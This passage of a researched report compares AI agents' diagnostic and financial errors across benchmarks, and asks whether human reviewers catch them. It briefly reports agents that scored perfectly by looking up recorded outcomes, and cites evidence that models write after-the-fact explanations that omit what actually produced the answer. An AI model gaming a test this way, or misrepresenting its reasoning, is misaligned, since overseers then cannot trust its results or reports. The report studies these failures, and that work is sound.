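| Using applications | 22.44% | 83.90% | 94.10% |
| Producing documents or records | 22.58% | 77.42% | 95.65% |

With the right memories, the agent answered 139 of 140 questions correctly (99.29%), so adding the actions corrected only one answer. The scaffold made a larger difference on the other tasks, closing about three-fifths of the rest of the gap for using applications and four-fifths for producing documents. This suggests that many of the remaining errors came from working out what to do. However, the success measure is lenient, because a session of either kind succeeds if the agent scores at least 75% on each type of memory the task needs, even if it does not finish the whole task correctly.

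The weight to give the last column depends on the work. A company can write the steps of a routine prescription renewal into ordinary code, which helps the agent in much the same way as the scaffold, but nobody can do this in advance for a patient with an unfamiliar combination of illnesses.

The contrast with HERB also shows that "question answering" covers tasks of very different difficulty. A model needs only a few stated facts to recall how a user's household has changed. To find the customer with the most active bugs, it has to collect reports from many places, remove the resolved ones and count the rest.

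### An ideal decision-maker as the standard

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests decisions in which nobody can know all the relevant facts. An agent manages orders for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Each week it sees stock levels, sales, freight prices and shipping delays, and must use them to infer six hidden conditions, such as whether a supplier is failing. Some signals are ambiguous. For example, a false alarm at the Suez Canal reduces the traffic count exactly as much as the first week of a real closure.

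An oracle that knew the true state of the canal would make the agent look careless for failing to know it too. Deb and Krishnan instead compare the agent with a program that receives the same weekly readings. The program uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to estimate each hidden condition. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost from a short list. The agent's skill score is:

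skill = (cost of a simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of a simple rule − ideal program's cost)

The simple rule tops up stock to a fixed level every week and ignores warning signs. In one run, the rule cost $9,101, Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, and the ideal program averaged $6,932. The agent saved $562 of the $2,169 difference between the rule and the ideal program, which gives it a skill score of 0.26. A score of 1 matches the ideal program, and a negative score means the simple rule would have been cheaper.

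The four models tested identified hidden problems about equally well, naming 84% to 88% of them in the written reasons for their orders, usually within a week. But their average skill ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5 to −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then bought so much stock and emergency shipping that it was still paying for them after the canal reopened. Claude Sonnet 5 once correctly identified a congested port, then cut back its sea orders and had empty shelves for four weeks. A reviewer who read only the agent's explanation would have found a correct diagnosis in both cases and might have approved the order.

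The ideal program had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents had only a description in words. That difference, rather than poor decisions, may explain some of the agents' shortfall.

### What a residual gap does not prove

Faults in the test, such as the wrong answer keys in τ-bench's airline tasks, may account for part of any remaining gap. When experts checked samples of Mem2ActBench, they approved 96.5% of the facts extracted from conversations but only 86.7% of the histories built from them. Errors in those histories could produce wrong answer keys, but probably not enough to explain most of a 46-point gap.

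The grader can be wrong too. In the October 2026 benchmark, a language model graded the answers that needed interpretation. Qin and colleagues compared its grades with those of two experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts agreed with each other at 0.93, and the model agreed with their final grades at 0.79. In VitaBench 2.0, GPT-4.1 both plays the user and grades the agent, so a mistake by the simulated user could count as the agent's failure.

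The tested model may also be out of date. Mem2ActBench used Qwen2.5 models from 2024. On HERB, the residual gap was 38 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, released about a year later. A gap measured on an old model is therefore weak evidence about the agent a hospital would buy today.

Errors in real use can also exceed the residual gap, because the test's designers choose the evidence knowing the answer. On HERB, the relevant evidence made up 0.2% of the text. Hospital staff do not know in advance which few pages of a patient's record will matter.

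If an agent still makes errors when it has complete information, that also does not show that a person would do better. The main results for HERB, VitaBench 2.0 and Mem2ActBench include no scores for people working from the same evidence, and people might also overlook a bug report or forget a customer's preference. Even a comparison of overall accuracy would not settle whether to keep a reviewer. A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent can still help by catching some of its mistakes, and a more accurate one does not help if they approve whatever the agent proposes.

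## Medical errors that remain when the system has the full case

Language models from the winter of 2024–25 named the right diagnosis in 84% to 90% of cases when researchers gave them every test result in the case report. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, using MedR-Bench, a benchmark they built from reports that doctors had published in medical journals.

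The researchers presented 957 of these cases in three settings, each starting with the patient's history and physical examination. In the first, the model could request tests once, and in the second it could do so for up to five rounds, while another language model played the patient and supplied the results. In the third, the oracle condition, it received all the results at once. The gain in this table is the difference between the second and third settings.

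| Model | One round of requests | Free requests | Full record | Gain from full record | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 72% | 76% | 90% | 14 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 69% | 69% | 87% | 18 | 13 |
| QwQ (November 2024) | 64% | 75% | 85% | 10 | 15 |
| Baichuan-M1 (January 2025) | 67% | 61% | 84% | 23 | 16 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 65% | 67% | 84% | 17 | 16 |

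For four of the five models, missing information caused more errors than remained when the models had the full case. Extra rounds of requests did little to reduce the errors caused by missing information. However many rounds they had, the models obtained only about 40% of the tests in the original report, and they often repeated requests for results they already had or that did not exist.

The true gap could be smaller or larger than the remaining 10 to 16 points. GPT-4o graded the answers, and when people checked 100 of its grades on diagnoses, 96 were right, so grading errors could explain some of the gap. But doctors write case reports after they know the answer, which makes the reports tidier than hospital records, where the gap could be larger. The models are also nearly two years old.

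### When the model must ask for the information

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case in its benchmark, OncoRounds, has three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital work-up and a final round in which genetic and molecular results become available. In every round, the model requests one item at a time until it commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Because the model sees only the results it requests, OncoRounds measures information-seeking and does not show how a model would perform if given the full case.

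The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. Models obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last round, where the results determine the exact type of cancer and therefore the treatment. Models that obtained more of the data scored higher (correlation 0.69). The correlation does not show how much any one model would improve by requesting more data, since a stronger model may request more and also reason better.

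Early mistakes tended to persist. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 34% were fully right by the last round. About half of the 307 diagnoses that began correct were no longer fully right by then, usually because the model named the right disease but not the precise subtype that the last round required. Some of the stronger models corrected their early mistakes much more often, including Claude Opus 4.6, which corrected seven of eight.

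Newer models can still reach the right diagnosis without doing all the necessary work. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), where models must question the patient and use clinical tools, Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but met the strict standard, which also covers the necessary questions and actions, in only 29.4%. Its main weakness was the required actions, which it completed in 44.1% of cases. GPT-6 Astra similarly diagnosed 87.4% of cases correctly and met the strict standard in 24.3%. A reviewer who looked only at the diagnosis would approve most of these cases and miss the skipped steps.

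### Why good reasoning can lead to a wrong diagnosis

Braitsch and colleagues also had a language model grade the reasoning of the 17 models that disclosed it in full, using a ten-point scale designed for judging how doctors document their reasoning. About 91% of the answers reached the threshold for high-quality reasoning, although average accuracy across all the models was 56.3%.

Answers score higher on the scale for a clear summary of the case, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, an explanation that links them to the findings, and attention to alternatives. A model can do most of this well with the results it has and still be wrong because it never requested the molecular test that would have changed the answer. The grader also judged errors by the information the model had at the time, and found errors in only 8.8% of answers.

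Models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls reasoning and accuracy decorrelated. But the scores are much less useful for judging whether one patient's diagnosis is right than for helping a hospital choose between models.

An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can justify an answer after the fact while leaving out the information that produced it. A doctor could check every line of such an explanation and find nothing wrong.

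### What happens when results are missing or false

Decision2Care, the agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), at each step gives a probability to every available option, such as each possible diagnosis, but writes no explanations. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For example, the agent orders a test when the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5.

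Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care, an agent that does not write text, on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly and took about two seconds per case. Agents that write text diagnosed between 86.1% and 91.7% of the same admissions correctly, with Claude Sonnet 5 scoring highest, but took more than 90 seconds per case. All of these agents choose which tests to look at, so some of their errors come from results they never requested and others from results they misread.

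Because the agent was fast, the researchers could repeat diagnoses with parts of the record removed. Among the 303 patients with a CT scan report, accuracy fell by 24 points when that report was removed. For pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas), removing two enzyme tests lowered accuracy by 54 points, and removing any other source made no difference. Guidelines base the diagnosis on those enzymes, so the agent was relying on the right evidence.

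The researchers then withheld the patient's history and, in a separate test, replaced the decisive results with normal ones. The agent kept cases where its confidence was at least 0.70 and escalated the rest to a clinician.

| Record | Accuracy on all cases | Share of cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.5% | About 50% | 98.5% |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% |
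| Decisive results replaced with normal ones | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |

The 22.2% score should not count against the agent, because a high score would have meant that it was ignoring the scan. A careful reader should become less sure of appendicitis when a scan report describes a healthy appendix. The agent's confidence also fell, so it escalated nearly all of these cases. It still decided about 23 of the 546 itself and got three or four of those wrong, so a hospital can't rely on low confidence to reveal every false or missing result.

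Bao and colleagues examined in detail one run in which the agent had access to the complete record. The agent made 71 wrong diagnoses and escalated 67 of them to a clinician. In each of the other four, a single imaging report pushed its confidence above the threshold. In one of these cases, the agent adopted the diagnosis from an ultrasound report that described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder. The patient's recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis caused by gallstones, and the agent had not ordered the enzyme tests. When the researchers added the enzyme result, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but confidence fell to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician.

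Another of the four was hardly a medical error. The agent named the bleeding that a scan showed after an operation, while the hospital had recorded the gallbladder disease that led to the operation.

### Models and physicians on the same cases

An error rate of 10% or 15% is hard to interpret without knowing how physicians do on the same cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians the records of 79 real emergency patients as they stood at three points in the visit. Neither side had to request anything. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses and usually couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written them. These are the shares of cases in which each named the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

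| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model led throughout, but its lead over the better physician shrank from 11 points to 4 as more information entered the record. With 79 cases, a 4-point lead amounts to three patients. The version published in *Science*, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), has 76 cases and similar results. The medical news service epocrates reports that the model was 67.1% accurate at triage, and EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports 81.6% at admission. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

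A larger comparison favours the machine more clearly. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called MIRA and four board-certified physicians on the same 311 emergency cases. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the physicians 78.1%. A second group, mostly doctors still in training, diagnosed 71.1% correctly. MIRA and the doctors had to question a simulated patient and order tests, and MIRA obtained 51% of the blood results on record while the board-certified physicians obtained 28%. Some of MIRA's lead may therefore come from requesting more test results, which is easier for software than for a doctor using an unfamiliar interface.

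*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* found a similar difference among 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.0%, and 15 junior physicians scored 77.5%.

None of these head-to-head tests used a model from the second half of 2026. The closest evidence is that Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed 91.7% of the Boston admissions. Physicians had earlier diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290 from the same source, but that sample had a different mix of diseases. On real records, models have matched or beaten physicians at diagnosing from text, though the physicians in these tests could not examine the patient or look at the scans themselves, as they would in a hospital.

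### The ceiling set by disagreement among experts

No system can score 100% against an answer key that experts dispute. Suppose that in 20 of 100 cases the evidence fits two diagnoses equally well, and the key contains whichever one the treating doctor wrote down. A perfect reasoner would match the key on the other 80 cases and on about half of these 20, for a score of about 90%. It would lose the other 10 points without making any mistake that a second doctor could identify.

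This probably explains some of the gap in these studies. Ferber and colleagues warn that measuring performance against a single recorded diagnosis can be misleading, because the record may omit some of what the treating doctors knew. Braitsch and colleagues say a definitive right answer is hard to establish for complex blood cancers, partly because treatment differs between the United States and Europe. Bokov and colleagues point to research on second opinions in which it was not always possible to tell which of two doctors had been more accurate.

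Experts who know the correct answer may still disagree about whether a diagnosis matches it. In one of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, two physicians graded a model's lists of possible diagnoses for 143 published cases and gave the same score in 84% of them.

Disagreement among doctors does not always limit a model's score. If they disagree because some of them made a mistake, and later surgery or a biopsy settles the matter, a model can be right more often than any of them. Disagreement limits the score only when nothing later settles the case, or when the model must answer before the decisive evidence exists.

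Some diseases are hard to tell apart at that early stage. Decision2Care and the three text-writing agents diagnosed at least 98.5% of appendicitis cases but only 37% to 53% of pneumonia cases. In Ferber and colleagues' study, both MIRA and the physicians did comparatively badly on pneumonia and urinary infections. This shared difficulty suggests that the record often lacks the information needed for a diagnosis, though it could also mean that hospitals record these diseases inconsistently. Decision2Care's largest source of error was confusing inflamed gallbladders with gallstones alone. Of its 144 wrong answers in cases of inflamed gallbladder, 103 were gallstones without inflammation.

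Current models are only moderately good at recognising such unresolved cases. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about health records, with separate scores for questions where the answer is "yes", the answer is "no", information is missing, or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 0.70 out of 1. All 16 models did worse on questions with ambiguous evidence than on those whose answer was "yes".

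The highest achievable score is probably lowest for treatment, because many diseases have several acceptable treatments. On MedR-Bench, models that received the full record and the confirmed diagnosis proposed a treatment matching the published one in 21% to 31% of cases. The grader was also less reliable for treatment, where its grades matched those of human checkers 84% of the time.

Systems score much better when researchers judge their treatment decisions against guidelines. Among patients whom Decision2Care had diagnosed correctly, 88% of its drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81% for the care the hospital documented on the first day. Nature Asia reports that Google's conversational system AMIE matched physicians at reasoning about patient management and was more precise about treatments. The low MedR-Bench figures therefore overstate how often the proposed treatments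 would have been harmful, but they don't measure how many would have been safe.

### Whether a doctor would catch these errors

The mistakes a model makes when it has the full record justify a doctor's check only if the doctor notices and corrects a large enough share of them (the detection rate) without replacing too many correct answers with wrong ones (false overrides).

Ferber and colleagues' results allow a rough test. MIRA was right on 273 of the 311 cases and the board-certified physicians on 243. Those totals alone do not show whether the physicians were right where the agent was wrong. But the statistical test in the paper depends only on the cases where one side was right and the other wrong, and the p-value it gives, 0.000287, fits only one division of the cases:

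| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

The physicians, working separately, were right in 18 of the 38 cases that the agent got wrong. If a hospital had used their answers in place of the agent's, it would have corrected those 18 errors and introduced 48 new ones. The cases the agent got wrong were also unusually hard for the physicians, who got 53% of them wrong, compared with 22% of all cases.

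A second opinion could still be useful despite these figures. Only one side was right in 66 cases, the agent in 48 and the other side in 18. A reviewer who always chose the right side in those cases would reach 291 correct diagnoses, or 94%, compared with the agent's 88%. Reviewing the record again may not be enough to tell which side is right, but a new test or an examination of the patient might be.

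The results for death predictions are less encouraging. Three intensive-care clinicians read the full records of 72 patients and predicted who would die within 90 days, then reviewed Decision2Care's predictions. Bao and colleagues had deliberately included many cases that the agent got wrong, 33 in all. In 20 of these, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong. The clinicians rated the agent's prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. Even if all 34 objections were to wrong predictions, the clinicians accepted wrong predictions about two-thirds of the time. Some of those ratings may have been fair, since a reasonable prediction about a very sick patient can still turn out wrong, but a reviewer who finds a wrong prediction reasonable will not correct it.

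The value of a human check also depends on what the reviewer looks at. Bao and colleagues believe a clinician would have weighed the misleading ultrasound report against the rest of the pancreatitis patient's record, but they did not test this. A doctor who read only the same report might well have accepted it, while one who looked at the images or ordered the missing enzyme tests would have had evidence that the agent lacked.

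The physicians in Ferber and colleagues' study also never saw the agent's answer, but a hospital reviewer usually would. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report that advice from these models makes physicians more accurate overall but also leads them to trust it when it is wrong.

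## Financial errors that remain when the system has the right evidence

Many financial questions have an answer that anyone can check against a company's accounts, such as whether its debts grew last year. Others ask for a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay, and nobody can check the answer until later. Only a forecast can turn out wrong when an agent has the right evidence and uses it perfectly.

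### Picking out the indicators that matter

*FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about companies in the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies listed in the United States. Some questions are about a company's accounts, some about its share price, and some about both. The full benchmark has 1,400 questions, but the main comparisons use 400 that a financial expert reviewed one by one.

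Each question comes with a list of indicators that experts considered sufficient to answer it, such as return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) or the volatility of the share price. Models answered under three conditions:

- All indicators: the model received every indicator the researchers had calculated, plus passages from the company's official filings where relevant, and had to work out which ones mattered.
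- Tools: the model received raw market data and could request calculated indicators.
- Selected indicators: in this oracle condition, the model received only the indicators on the experts' list, without the answer.

These are average scores for four of the seven models, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | All indicators | Tools | Selected indicators | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.69 | 4.57 | 4.88 | 0.12 |
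| Llama-4-Scout | 3.53 | 3.35 | 4.19 | 0.81 |
| Phi-4 | 3.68 | 3.25 | 4.06 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.91 | 2.89 | 3.47 | 1.53 |

All seven models did better when given only the right indicators than when given all of them. They had the right indicators in both conditions, so the gain came from not having to pick them out. Tools helped most models with share-price questions, raising GPT-5.4-mini's score from 4.44 to 4.61. But on questions about accounts, its score fell from 4.77 to 4.42 with tools, probably because it did not request all the context it needed.

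GPT-5.4-mini's residual gap is small, at 3% of the range between the lowest and highest possible scores, but the share of its answers that were wrong could be different. A model would average 4.88 if 97% of its answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1, or if 88% scored 5 and the rest scored 4. Each answer's score is itself an average of marks for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, so an answer with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would still score 4. The average therefore does not show how many answers contain a wrong figure, which a bank would want to know.

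Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, graded the answers. A financial expert separately marked 48 of them, and none of the expert's marks differed from the model's by more than two points. However, the model scored relevance slightly too high, and even a small bias matters when the measured gap is 0.12.

The paper also reports much lower scores from a separate retrieval experiment, where GPT-5.4-mini averaged 2.81 without documents and 2.98 with retrieved filings and raw prices. The difference between 2.98 and 4.69 does not measure how much ready-made indicators help, because the retrieval experiment was run and graded differently. Its models wrote several drafts and chose one, and its grader marked answers with and without documents against the same package of evidence.

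### Reading one passage

In October 2026, *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the strongest current models, which do not include GPT-5.4-mini, on a narrower task. The models read 483 passages from American companies' annual reports and matched each to one of 11 accounting relationships, such as a dividend payment or an interest expense. They were given the passage, several pages of surrounding text and definitions of the relationships, so they did not have to search for anything.

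Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 92.8%, or 448 of the 483 passages. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were all within three passages of it. The strongest model that a bank could run on its own computers scored 84.1%.

Some of Fable's 35 errors may be matters of opinion. The three accounting specialists who labelled the passages had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the lowest level, so the models could probably do better. But the test used only passages that every model in an earlier experiment had picked out of the reports, which may have left out the obscure ones. Sorting passages is also only one step in a financial analysis, and an analyst would still have to decide what to do with the result.

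Different models often failed on the same passages. Qwen3.6-27B made 77 errors, and Gemma-4-12B, from another company, was also wrong on 58 of those passages. A bank that used Gemma to check Qwen would therefore get a correct second answer for only 19 of the 77.

*Bypassing Document Ingestion* (Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that numbers are easier for a model than explanations. The researchers connected GPT-4o mini to the data service of LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, so it could request items such as balance sheets and cash-flow statements. They gave it 5,703 questions from FinDER, a benchmark about company filings. When the retrieved material had a good relevance rating, the model correctly answered 73.8% of questions about financial figures and 47.6% of the others, many of which required descriptive information from a filing.

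Material with a good rating could still lack the necessary fact, so this was not a true oracle condition. The paper's totals imply that, with poorly rated material, the model still answered correctly about 61% of questions about financial figures and about 50% of other questions. Well-rated material therefore brought no improvement on the other questions. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, both wrote and graded the answers, which is another reason not to treat the remaining 26% and 52% as the error rates of a current agent.

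### Comparing companies and years

Analysts often have to compare several documents, which gives a model more chances to attach a correct number to the wrong company or year. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of 2,500 questions, which covered single sections of company filings, comparisons between companies, and changes at one company over several years. The models received the relevant text for each question. Three language models graded the answers as correct, partly correct (accurate but missing something important), incorrect, or a failure to answer.

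| | One section | Across companies | Across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search, correct | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 with web search, incorrect | 15.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1, correct | 38.6% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Fin-R1, correct | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Human experts, correct | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Human experts, incorrect | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The 17 models' average accuracy fell from 29% on questions about single sections to 10% on comparisons across companies and 14% on comparisons across years. Fin-R1, a model specialised for finance, had the highest score on single sections, but its score dropped sharply on the comparisons. GPT-5's share of correct answers did not fall, but its share of incorrect answers nearly doubled when it had to compare companies, because fewer of its answers were partly correct.

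In one reported error, a model found the right revenue shares, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years. A reviewer who only confirmed that both figures appear in the filings would approve this answer. In another error, a model credited the water company Cadiz with a different company's improved finances, although Cadiz's own cash position had worsened.

The human experts did far better than any model, the opposite of what most recent diagnostic studies found. The models' age explains part of the difference. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Fin-RATE has no results for the models that lead FinGREAT. The grading is also strict about completeness, and a language model drafted the questions and reference answers, though people checked each one. Even so, the experts answered fewer than 3% of questions of each type incorrectly, so in late 2025 a competent analyst who redid the work from scratch would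 have caught many of GPT-5's mistakes. The study did not test whether an analyst who saw GPT-5's answer first would catch as many.

Jiang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 passages that a search program had retrieved, using a sample of 500 questions of each kind. With the best search method for each kind, it correctly answered 26% of questions on single sections, 11% of those across companies and 19% of those across years. On company comparisons, it scored about 33 points lower with retrieved passages than with the right text, and even with the right text it was 39 points behind the human experts. By that measure, better search would have closed less than half of the gap, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck.

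A company can remove some of these errors by giving its agent better instructions. *FinSkillOps* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns repeated mistakes, such as mixing up reporting periods, into written rules for later questions. Over 12 rounds, the share of answers that were not fully correct fell from 20.0% to 12.5% on a separate set of 200 questions. Only six of the 33 proposed rules passed the researchers' tests, and five of the rejected rules had made previously correct answers wrong. The system had to search for its own evidence, so some of the remaining errors may come from missing information.

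### Accurate figures that answer a different question

An answer can also mislead even when all its figures are genuine. FinTradeBench includes a question about whether NVIDIA's pullback in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. The share price did not pull back that month, but three of the four leading models in Agrawal and colleagues' example answered as if it had and recommended buying.

More often, the question leaves something out. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied this with Indian mutual funds in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*. Over three years, the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought through a distributor, because their fees included the distributor's commission. Someone who asks for "the returns" could mean either. On one million rupees, the difference over the three years is about 29,300 rupees.

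The researchers ran three experiments. The first used 22 questions, each in one precise and two vague wordings. A model received no data, a single record with an ambiguous name, or every candidate figure with a clear label. One question asked for the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The ambiguous record contained only the month's change in the funds' total assets, labeled "growth", which also rises when the market does. GPT-4.1 reported this number as the net inflow, but it was 2.9 times too large.

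Fourteen of the questions came with an ambiguous record whose figure was not the one requested. These are the wrong answers to those questions:

| Models and data | Wrong answers out of 126 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B together, all figures labelled | 7 |
| The same three models together, ambiguous record | 96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ambiguous record | 38 |
| Each of four other models, ambiguous record | 99 to 113 |

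GPT-6.1 Sol usually pointed out the problem or asked the user what they meant, though it was still wrong 30% of the time. The other models mostly used whatever number they had. However, three of the four in the last row are small open models, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash is a current commercial one. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can avoid most of these errors, but not whether most strong models do.

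An ambiguous record lacks the requested figure, so it is not an oracle condition. The labelled data comes much closer to one, and the error rate with it was below 6%. A fund company could therefore prevent most of these mistakes by supplying all the candidate figures with clear labels. Renaming the single record is less effective. In a follow-up with three small models, an accurate name cut mislabelled answers from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record concerned something clearly different, such as another company. When the record held a closely related figure, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, mislabelled answers fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72.

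Such an error can reverse an investment judgment. All nine answers to one question wrongly stated that large-company funds had beaten India's Nifty 50 share index. They compared the funds' 8.2% return with the record's 7.6% for the index, a figure that left out dividends. With dividends included, as Indian regulators require for this comparison, the index returned 8.9%.

In the second experiment, 11 current models received real fund records with the direct and distributor versions labelled. Most models gave both figures when the user had not specified one. In 61 of 84 matched pairs, swapping the table's columns also swapped the order of the figures in the answer. This is a milder fault, since the user can see both numbers.

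The third experiment tested whether agents took account of the investor's circumstances. In one question, an investor living outside India asks how much a sale of fund units will pay into their bank account. The fund must withhold tax for non-residents, and an agent that overlooks this overstates the payment by about 16,500 rupees. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status in all 15 runs of one set, but in 14 it still repeated a calculation tool's figure for a resident. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered this question and a second one about tax correctly in all 20 of their runs.

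Yadav and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro for the third experiment because it had failed in earlier trials, and they wrote the ambiguous records themselves. They say their results show how these errors arise, not how often customers would encounter them. The errors still matter for checking because an automatic checker or a clerk who compares the answer with the database will find that the number matches. To catch the error, the clerk has to reread the customer's question and check what the number measures.

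### Forecasts that complete information cannot settle

All these questions could be answered from facts that existed when they were asked. Whether a company will repay its loan next year, or its share price will rise next week, is not yet a fact. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which reported earnings of $0.27 a share in April 2025, when analysts had expected $0.42, and saw its shares rise by nearly 20% within days. An analyst who read every published figure correctly could easily have predicted a fall. FinTradeBench avoids this problem by grading how well an answer uses the evidence available at the time, not whether the trade would have made money.

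Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, measured the limit on forecasting exactly by inventing a world in which they knew every probability. In their credit-risk test, eight factors describe a simulated company, and the company defaults if:

cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing access + R < debt service + principal due

The remaining factors, such as dependence on a few large customers, adjust the terms of this rule. R stands for chance events, and no forecaster sees it. R is 0 in 76% of cases, −1 and +1 in 9% each, and −3 and +3 in 3% each.

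Suppose a forecaster knows the rule and all eight factors. The chance of default then depends on the company's margin, which is the left side of the rule minus the right side, leaving out R:

| Margin | Chance of default | Best forecast | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0% | Repays | 0% |
| From 1 to just under 3 | 3% | Repays | 3% |
| From 0 to just under 1 | 12% | Repays | 12% |
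| From −1 to just under 0 | 88% | Defaults | 12% |

The pattern continues symmetrically below −1. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore be wrong about some companies, but never more than 12% of them. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. To calculate it, the researchers take the smaller of each company's chance of default and chance of repayment, then average these values over all companies.

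The minimum error rate rises when information is missing. Dai and colleagues also ran the test with the cash buffer hidden, and then with the principal due hidden as well. In one example with both hidden, a healthcare company has a 12.3% chance of default, so the best forecast is that it will repay, which will be wrong about one time in eight.

A model that scores above the limit on a large test probably had access to the answers. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents access to the recorded outcomes, and some of the agents' programs predicted every outcome correctly, often by looking it up. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, average accuracy was below the limit.

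The 12% is not an estimate for real lending, because the researchers chose how much chance to include. Nobody knows the exact limit for real borrowers, but there is evidence of how much uncertainty good models leave. *Credit Scores* used records from the credit bureau Experian to compare a conventional credit score with a newer model. <br>

In *Credit Scores* (2024), 48% of the borrowers whom both methods rated subprime, the riskiest group, defaulted. The newer model's predicted default rate was within five percentage points of the actual rate in every risk group. A lender using it would know roughly how many of these subprime borrowers would default, but not which ones. If it refused them all, about half of the people it turned away would have repaid.

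Results also vary widely with the data. *PaMIR* (2026) tests standard statistical models on public loan records. One common type of model scored 0.59 on one dataset and 0.92 on another at telling defaulters from other borrowers, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Better methods or richer records might improve on these figures.

The uncertainty exists partly because many defaults follow events that happen after the lender decides. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, studied American homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth. Negative life events, such as a loss of income, were the sole cause of 70% of their defaults, while the fall in the home's value was the sole cause of 6%. Even an agent that reads a loan application perfectly can't learn from it whether the borrower will lose their job next year.

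Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such error irreducible, because the limit always depends on the forecaster's information. A lender that sees a borrower's income each month can notice trouble that did not show in the original application. A human reviewer working from the agent's file faces the same limit as the agent, but may do better by phoning the borrower and learning something new.

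Because defaults can be forecast only imperfectly, an agent that gives a loan a 12% chance of default may have made no mistake if the borrower defaults. But if 30 out of 100 such loans default in an ordinary year, the agent's probabilities are probably too low, and a reviewer could discover this only by looking at the loans together.

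## How well people catch the errors of a system that is usually right

A human check stops an error only if the reviewer recognises it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, makes recognition less likely. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice. For example, a doctor who correctly suspects heart failure may change the diagnosis because the software suggests pneumonia. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the software did not flag it, such as a small tumour on a scan.

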